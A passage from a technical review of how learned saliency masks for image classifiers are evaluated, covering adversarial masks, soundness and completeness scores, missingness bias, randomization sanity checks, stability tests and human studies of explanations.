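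Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this by making masks for wrong labels. They made a "cat" mask for a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship and a "frog" mask for a picture of a bird. For the complete pictures, the classifier gave the right label a probability of at least 0.99 and the wrong label at most 0.00001. They then computed each mask's insertion score, using a grey background instead of a blurred one. The masks for the right labels scored about 0.94 and 0.90, while the "cat" mask scored about 0.18 and the "frog" mask about 0.71.

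Gupta and colleagues made these masks with their own procedure rather than Fong's. Their procedure fills the hidden pixels with parts of other training images. It also included a total-variation penalty, so the example shows that this kind of smoothing is not a complete defence.

#### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Gupta and colleagues apply both ideas to masks. Let f be the probability that the network gives a label on the complete image, and g the insertion score of the mask made for that label. Then:

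completeness = the smaller of g/f and 1

soundness = the smaller of f/g and 1

Completeness is low when the mask gives too little support to a label that the network rates as probable, and soundness is low when the mask gives too much support to a label that the network rates as improbable. A small minimum value for g in the first formula and for f in the second keeps negligible probabilities from dominating. With the minimum of 0.001 for f that Gupta and colleagues use in their main experiments, the "frog" mask has a soundness of 0.001/0.71, or about 0.0014. To score a method, they take the lowest value across labels for each image and average these values over the images.

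Their worked example is a picture that the classifier labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They compare their own masks, at two smoothing strengths, with a mask from a network that Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. The table gives the published ratios, some of which differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores.

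| | Strong smoothing | Weak smoothing | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Completeness, "desk" | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Soundness, "desk" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Completeness, "desktop computer" | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Soundness, "desktop computer" | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |
| **Worst completeness** | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
| **Worst soundness** | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

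The weakly smoothed masks have the best completeness. But the one for "desktop computer" has an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the probability that the network gives the label on the complete picture, so its soundness is only 0.44. Phang and colleagues' perfect soundness is less meaningful than it seems, because their method returns the same mask whatever the label and so does not search for a mask that would justify a wrong one.

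#### How much smoothing helps

Smoothing generally makes masks sounder, which supports Fong's design. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, learning the mask on a grid four times coarser raised soundness from 0.58 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.86 to 0.84. Increasing the smoothness penalty tenfold raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.84. The main argument for coarse grids and smoothness penalties had been that they avoid masks that look like artifacts to people. Gupta and colleagues, who thank Fong for comments on a draft, give a reason that depends only on the network's output.

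The benefit is much smaller in a harder test on CIFAR-10. The table compares soundness for the network's two most likely labels with soundness for the worst of all the labels. The worst-label test also used a narrower range of pixels.

| Smoothness penalty | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness, two most likely labels | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, worst label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

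Here the minimum value for f was 0.1, and an insertion score cannot exceed 1, so the lowest possible soundness is 0.10. Without smoothing, almost every picture therefore had some wrong label that a mask could support with near certainty. Even with the strongest penalty, the highest-scoring wrong label typically scored about 0.5 on insertion.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method on Imagenette. Its soundness was 0.60, below the 0.69 of a random heatmap. Soundness alone makes the random heatmap look better than it is, because it isn't designed to support any label. Its completeness was only 0.38, against 0.57 for the 2017 method. Gupta and colleagues also used another programmer's version of the method, which differs slightly from the original, and filled the gaps with grey instead of blur, so their results are a reason for caution about the 2017 masks but not a precise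 measurement of them.

#### Artifact or selective evidence?

Soundness can be low because a mask leaves out opposing evidence, not only because its shape fools the network. Gupta and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of a sum. If six features contribute 3, −1, 2, −1, 2 and −1, the total is 4 and the answer is positive. If a mask keeps only the three negative features, the classifier gives the opposite answer, even though the mask has no edges or swirls that could fool it.

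Requiring the mask to keep an unbroken run of at least two features prevents this, because no such run has a negative sum. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that if the features are in random order and the required run is long enough, it is very unlikely that any run will support the wrong answer. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of features and with the inverse square of the classifier's margin (the total's distance from zero).

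The "frog" mask may therefore have kept a few froglike patches of the bird and hidden the rest, or the mask's shape may have produced the high score. The insertion score can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a high score for the masked picture doesn't show that the network reached its original answer in the same way.

### Training the classifier along with the masks

Phang and colleagues try to prevent adversarial masks by changing the classifier. Following Konrad Zolna and colleagues, they keep training it on masked images, store 30 of its past versions, and train the masking network against versions drawn from this pool. A mask that exploits a quirk of one version is then less likely to succeed.

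Using a changing pool of classifiers helped with deletion but not with preservation. When Phang and colleagues trained the masking network only to lower the class score by hiding pixels, boxes drawn around its masks missed the object in 41.2% of pictures with a fixed classifier and 34.0% with the changing pool. When they trained it only to keep the score high, the boxes missed in 39.8% of pictures with the fixed classifier and 40.3% with the pool. This may be because an artifact can break a correct classification more easily than it can produce one.

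Phang and colleagues say that masks trained against the pool show what any classifier might find useful, but may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. That is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know why a given classifier relied on a spoon to recognise chocolate sauce.

### Missingness bias

Removing part of an image can mislead a classifier even when no optimiser chose which part to remove. Saachi Jain and colleagues studied this effect, called missingness bias, in 2022. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that hiding random 16-by-16-pixel squares makes ResNets more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword". The fill colour also affects the prediction. Their ResNet-50 often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the removed parts were filled with black.

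Balasubramanian and Feizi hid more and more squares of each image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy across all the amounts hidden. They compared layer masking, their own remedy, with filling the squares with grey.

| Order of removal | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important first | 0.374 | 0.484 |

When removed squares were filled with grey, removing random squares lowered accuracy more than removing the most important ones first. That would make little sense if accuracy fell only because evidence was missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that important squares tend to lie together, while random ones are scattered and resemble a maze. With layer masking, removing the important squares first lowers accuracy more, as expected.

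Layer masking runs the network only on the visible part of the image. Before each layer, it sets the hidden area to zero and fills a narrow band along the boundary with averages of neighbouring values, so that the layer doesn't respond to an artificial edge. It also passes on a record of which outputs depend on visible pixels, and later layers ignore the rest. With layer masking, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly when half the squares were removed.

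The method requires access to the network's layers, whereas blurring requires only the picture. It also uses all-or-nothing masks, so it would need some adaptation to work with Fong's optimiser, which relies on intermediate mask values.

Gupta and colleagues are less worried about unfamiliar inputs. They say in a footnote that trained image networks usually still work well on masked images, but they give no measurements there. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that this depends on how the image is masked. Average accuracy was 0.787 when they greyed out irregular segments that followed the contents of the picture, starting with the least important, and 0.240 when they greyed out random squares. Fong's compact, smooth masks probably cause less trouble than scattered squares, but these experiments didn't test blur.

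### The price of realistic removal

Another remedy is to fill the masked region with plausible content. Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues do this with a generative model in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). In one of their examples, the resulting mask highlights part of the net around a fish, which Dabkowski and Gal's mask leaves out. Chang and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses the net as context.

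A good generator can restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which the generator may redraw if the rest of the dog is visible. In the preservation game, the optimiser could then leave the snout out of the mask without penalty, even if the classifier depends on it. Kolek and colleagues avoid generated fill-ins for this reason. Qiu and colleagues add that generators are slow and that a realistic-looking picture may still be out-of-distribution.

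Generated fill-ins didn't improve localisation in Phang and colleagues' experiments either. With a fixed classifier, the boxes missed the object in 36.1% of pictures without any special fill-in, 36.2% with blur, 39.4% with one generator and 39.6% with another. Locating objects is an imperfect test of an explanation, but these results give no reason to think Fong's masks would have found objects better with a generator instead of blur.

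Qiu and colleagues keep the unrealistic images but give them less weight. They multiply each class probability by an inlier score, which estimates how typical the edited image is. An image with a probability of 0.9 and an inlier score of 0.3 would count as 0.27. They apply this weighting to methods that average over many edited images, such as RISE, but not to learned masks. The weighting requires an additional trained model. Also, the inlier score depends on how closely the image resembles the nearest class, so hiding the object can lower the score even if the edit looks natural.

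Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining instead. In their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest in each training image and train new classifiers on the altered images. Because these classifiers have been trained on images with holes, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels carried useful information. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that retraining takes a lot of computation and tests a new network rather than the one under study. Their sunglasses example also suggests that a retrained network could learn to recognise a class from the shape of the hole.

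Phang and colleagues' results illustrate the stand-in problem. Both of their masking networks passed ROAR. The one trained against the changing pool was better at removing useful information, though they consider it less suitable for explaining a particular classifier. ROAR therefore seems to measure which pixels are informative in general, not which ones a given network uses.

### Fong's response

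In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi wanted edits that resembled plausible imaging effects. They had no access to the process that generates images, so they called blur, noise and a constant colour "obvious proxies" and never claimed that these fill-ins were realistic. In her thesis, Fong presents Chang and colleagues' work as an extension of her method and reports their argument that generated content brings the edited images closer to the training data. She doesn't dispute the argument, but she doesn't say that blur had distorted her own masks. She also suggests trying other values for silenced channels, including generated ones, and says that comparing replacement values is often a useful way to understand a network.

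Fong and Vedaldi came closer to a remedy in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019), although they were working on a different problem. They trained classifiers on partly hidden pictures to make them more accurate on complete ones. They put each picture into the same batch twice, once whole and once with some regions replaced by an average colour. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.40% to 77.02% when they hid an average of about half of each occluded copy, and to 77.25% when they used six large squares. The weaker networks, AlexNet and two versions of VGG16, gained almost nothing from random occlusion.

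This suggests that developers could make hidden regions familiar to a strong classifier without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures, though Fong and Vedaldi did not offer it as a reply to critics of the masks. In a further experiment, a ResNet50 trained only on occluded pictures did about as well on complete pictures as one trained on both. Fong and Vedaldi tested accuracy only on complete pictures and didn't compute learned masks for the retrained networks, so they leave open whether the masks would become more faithful. Occlusion training also can't help to explain a classifier already trained in the usual way.

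## Sanity checks, stability tests and studies with people

Adversarial masks depend on the classifier in a misleading way, but some other heatmaps hardly depend on it at all. Some published heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and proposed two tests for detecting heatmaps that hardly depend on the classifier.

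### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The first test randomizes the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and checks whether the heatmap changes. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random values layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

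The second test compares the heatmaps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The latter can only guess the labels of pictures it hasn't seen, so if a heatmap is the same for both networks, it can't explain anything about how pictures relate to their labels.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the small networks. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed.

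Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the heatmap values, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the heatmaps remained similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. Integrated gradients behaves roughly like the gradient multiplied by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is random.

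Adebayo and colleagues didn't test learned masks. They cite Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper among the methods that learn an explanation for each image, but all the methods they tested use gradients directly. They also note that the gradient of a linear classifier equals its weights, so it passes the weight test. Fong and Vedaldi had objected that this gradient is the same for every image, so a method can pass the weight test while ignoring the image.

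### Extremal masks on a randomized network

In 2019, Fong and colleagues ran the weight test on extremal perturbations. They randomized VGG16's weights from the last layer to the first and computed masks covering 5%, 10% and 20% of three pictures: a junco (a small bird), corn and an Irish terrier. The masks began to look random only when the randomization reached the convolutional layers, at conv5_1 or conv4_1. When they randomized single layers instead, the masks looked random at around fc6 or conv5_1.

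When only the three fully connected layers at the end were randomized, the masks still reflected the object. Fong and colleagues explain that the output is then a random mixture of features from the layers below, and those features still describe the object.

The masks pass this test, but the evidence is weak. Fong and colleagues judged them by eye, although the 2018 study had warned against relying on visual inspection. They gave no similarity score, which would have been easy to compute because the area is fixed. Two nearly binary masks that each cover 10% of a picture should share about a tenth of their area if their positions are unrelated, or somewhat more if both tend towards the centre. Their claim that the masks change "unlike other backprop-based methods" is too broad, since the gradient and Grad-CAM had already passed. They also didn't report the label test.

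Fong and colleagues used the hybrid objective, which also penalises a high class score outside the mask, for the example images that test whether the method depends on the weights. They used the preservation objective for the pointing game, which tests how well the method locates objects. The two versions probably respond similarly to random weights, but the published examples don't establish this.

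Extremal perturbations could hardly have failed the sanity check completely, because the optimiser uses the network's score at every step. Passing makes it unlikely that the masks merely trace the most prominent object regardless of the network. But it doesn't rule out adversarial masks, which exploit the quirks of a particular set of weights and so should also change when those weights change.

### Sensitivity to the class

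A heatmap can depend on the weights and still look the same whichever class it is supposed to explain. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, devised a test for this fault. Vedaldi was also an author, and Fong included the paper as an appendix to her thesis. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, and made two heatmaps of each, one for the class that the network considered most likely and one for the class it considered least likely. They then computed the rank correlation between the two:

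class sensitivity = correlation(map for the most likely class, map for the least likely class)

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the heatmap for the network's most likely class with the heatmap for its least likely class. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the pixels in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. The researchers wanted a value near 0, because the least likely class is normally absent from the picture and its heatmap should be uninformative. In one example, the most likely class was a corgi and the least likely was a black widow spider.

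On VGG16, guided backpropagation and excitation backprop scored close to 1 at every layer, so their heatmaps barely distinguished the two classes. Contrastive excitation backprop came closest to 0. Grad-CAM and several other methods that add up positive and negative contributions had negative scores. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the network having learned that evidence for one class counts against the other. That explanation is reasonable, and it means a negative score isn't necessarily a fault in the method.

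Their remedy, meta-saliency, takes one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the heatmap. If θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the network's error on that class, the method replaces the gradient at θ with the gradient at

θ′ = θ − 2ε∇ℓ(θ)

where ε is 0.001 in the experiment. Rebuffi and colleagues expected a step towards an absent class to destroy any structure in its heatmap. The correlations did move closer to zero for nearly all methods, at the cost of one more forward and backward pass. However, the heatmap now describes a slightly altered network. Meta-saliency also made heatmaps slower to change in the weight test, where it took more randomized layers to scramble them. An improvement on one check can thus look like a setback on another.

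Rebuffi and colleagues tested only methods that send a signal backwards through the network, not Fong's masks. The 2019 supplement shows a few pictures where extremal masks pick out different objects for different labels, such as "chair" and "person". This is encouraging, but all those objects are in the pictures. The harder case is a class missing from the picture, because the optimiser must still return a mask of the required area.

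Two older methods related to the masks, RISE and sliding-square occlusion, did well on a similar test in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), with correlations near or below zero. Guided backpropagation did worst, producing almost identical heatmaps for "cat" and "bed". Neither RISE nor occlusion learns a mask, though, so the result may not apply to Fong's methods.

### What a pass or a failure means

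In her thesis, Fong compares these checks to unit tests, the short tests programmers write to catch specific faults. She says the checks "do not positively evaluate attribution quality" and only detect undesirable properties. She groups them with a test by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, which adds the same amount to every pixel in a way that doesn't affect the model's predictions and checks that the heatmap doesn't change either. She describes the class test as randomly permuting the class being explained, which differs slightly from the paper's account.

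Fong's view sets a sensible limit on what her own 2019 result can prove, and it is still current. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats the two randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Other researchers have questioned whether failing the tests is conclusive.

#### The choice of task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and two similar heatmaps could both be correct. Many ImageNet images have the same problem because they show a single, centred object.

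Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. A ResNet18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

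The result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but it doesn't make the method safe to use on ordinary pictures, where its heatmaps may still look the same for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods. Their paired pictures would be a better test of extremal perturbations than those of the junco, the corn and the terrier, because the correct region is known in advance.

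#### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that some of the team had helped to invent, did badly on the weight test. But both methods clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when the team blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

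They trace part of the contradiction to the similarity score. Researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index, SSIM, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If one heatmap is pure noise, the covariance and the factor are both about 0. Binder and colleagues prove that, among patches with no negative covariance, unrelated noise gives the lowest expected score. Random noise would therefore do extremely well on a test that counts low similarity as success. Such a test favours the noisy gradient over smooth heatmaps, including Fong's masks.

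They also question the randomization itself. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass unmarked both before and after those layers are randomized. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely alter the output. In a ResNet-34, for example, the class scores before and after one layer was randomized were clearly correlated.

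This supports Fong and colleagues' explanation of why their masks still reflected the object when only the last layers of VGG16 had random weights. It also means a method whose heatmaps change sooner is not necessarily better. Binder and colleagues accept that heatmaps should depend on the weights, but object to using the test to rank methods.

#### Recent practice

Researchers still use the weight test, often with these criticisms in mind. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among established measures of fidelity and describes a variant that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

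The choice of similarity score can reverse the result of a randomization test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a heatmap built into an image classifier was compared with its original version after complete randomization. Their cosine similarity of 0.963 would suggest a clear failure, while their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth heatmaps with only positive values. For instance, the lists 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 rank their entries in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is about 0.99. In the same experiment, RISE also had a cosine similarity near 1 but much less overlap.

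### How stable the 2017 masks are

Ideally, a mask should change with the network but not much with arbitrary settings. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the effect of such settings on seven attribution methods, including meaningful perturbations. They used 1,735 ImageNet pictures that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image.

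For the 2017 masks, Bansal and colleagues varied three settings:

- **Blur radius:** they compared the default of 10 with 5 and 30. For the standard ResNet, a larger radius tended to make the masks noisier and sparser. For the adversarially trained version, it made them smoother and more localised.
- **Number of steps:** they compared the default of 300 with 10, 150 and 450. The masks for the standard networks varied dramatically, while those for the adversarially trained networks settled within about 10 steps.
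- **Random seed:** they started the search from random masks and changed the seed that generates them, which also changed the result.

The last test departs from Fong and Vedaldi's procedure, which starts from a centred circle of blur. Bansal and colleagues argue that the circle biases the search towards a certain kind of explanation, and say that users often start from a random mask to avoid this. Keeping the circle avoids the variation that random masks introduce, but not the bias.

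To compare the settings, Bansal and colleagues averaged the insertion score over all 1,735 pictures for each value of a setting, then calculated the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation was 74 times as large for the number of steps as for the seed, and 16.6 times as large for the blur radius. A new seed may still improve one picture's mask and worsen another's, because such changes largely cancel out in the average. They warn that averages can hide the instability of individual explanations.

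Part of the variation across step counts could come from a setting that few people would choose, since a search that stops after 10 steps instead of 300 may be unfinished. The effect of blur is harder to dismiss, because there is no single correct radius.

Explanations were more stable for the adversarially trained classifiers. In the settings where Bansal and colleagues compared all methods, the explanations' accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on average than for the standard networks. But these classifiers were also much less accurate, with the ResNet scoring 56.25% on ImageNet, compared with 75.59% for the standard version.

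Bansal and colleagues did not test extremal perturbations, although the method had been available since 2019. Their finding about blur could well apply to it, because it also blurs the hidden region and has no principled way to choose the strength. Fixing the area prevents a mask from becoming sparser as the blur increases, but a different blur could still move the mask or change which area reaches the threshold. The number of steps could matter too.

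The result for random seeds is less relevant to extremal perturbations, which start from a uniform mask. The 2019 paper gives a starting value of 1 for every pixel, while a caption in the supplement gives ½. Fong and colleagues don't report whether the starting value affects the final mask.

### From masks to their users

Similarity and insertion scores can't measure whether an explanation helps anyone. In her thesis, Fong says that researchers agreed little on how to evaluate interpretability techniques and often relied on their own metrics or chosen examples. She also expects the field's close ties to industry to make its evaluations less rigorous, and wants a more diverse group of people to help develop the metrics.

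In 2020, Fong, Iro Laina and Vedaldi introduced two human evaluation metrics for the groups of images that a network forms without labels. At Princeton, she and her colleagues went on to study more directly how people use explanations. According to her Princeton University page, HIVE (2022) is a framework for evaluating different kinds of visual explanation with people. It measures whether users can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones and whether they can understand the explanation.

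Distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions would be a demanding test for Fong's masks, because a search for the best mask can find strong support for a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues showed this with a "frog" mask for a picture of a bird. A person who saw only the selected region might trust a mistaken prediction more.

For *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Fong and her colleagues interviewed 20 users of a real-world AI application about what explanations they needed, how they intended to use them and how they perceived existing methods. Interviews can reveal needs that a heatmap doesn't meet, but they can't measure whether it improves decisions. A second 2023 study, *Humans, AI, and Context*, examined what affected users' trust in a computer vision application. Neither these studies nor HIVE tested Fong's masks.

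Fong returned to the idea of hiding parts of an image in her work with students. In her thesis, she had suggested an interactive tool that would let a person edit a picture and watch the effect on the network. Her Princeton University page lists a student project from summer 2022 on an interactive perturbation visualization tool. When a person chooses the region to hide, no optimiser can search for a shape that fools the network, but the tool still has to fill the hidden region with something.
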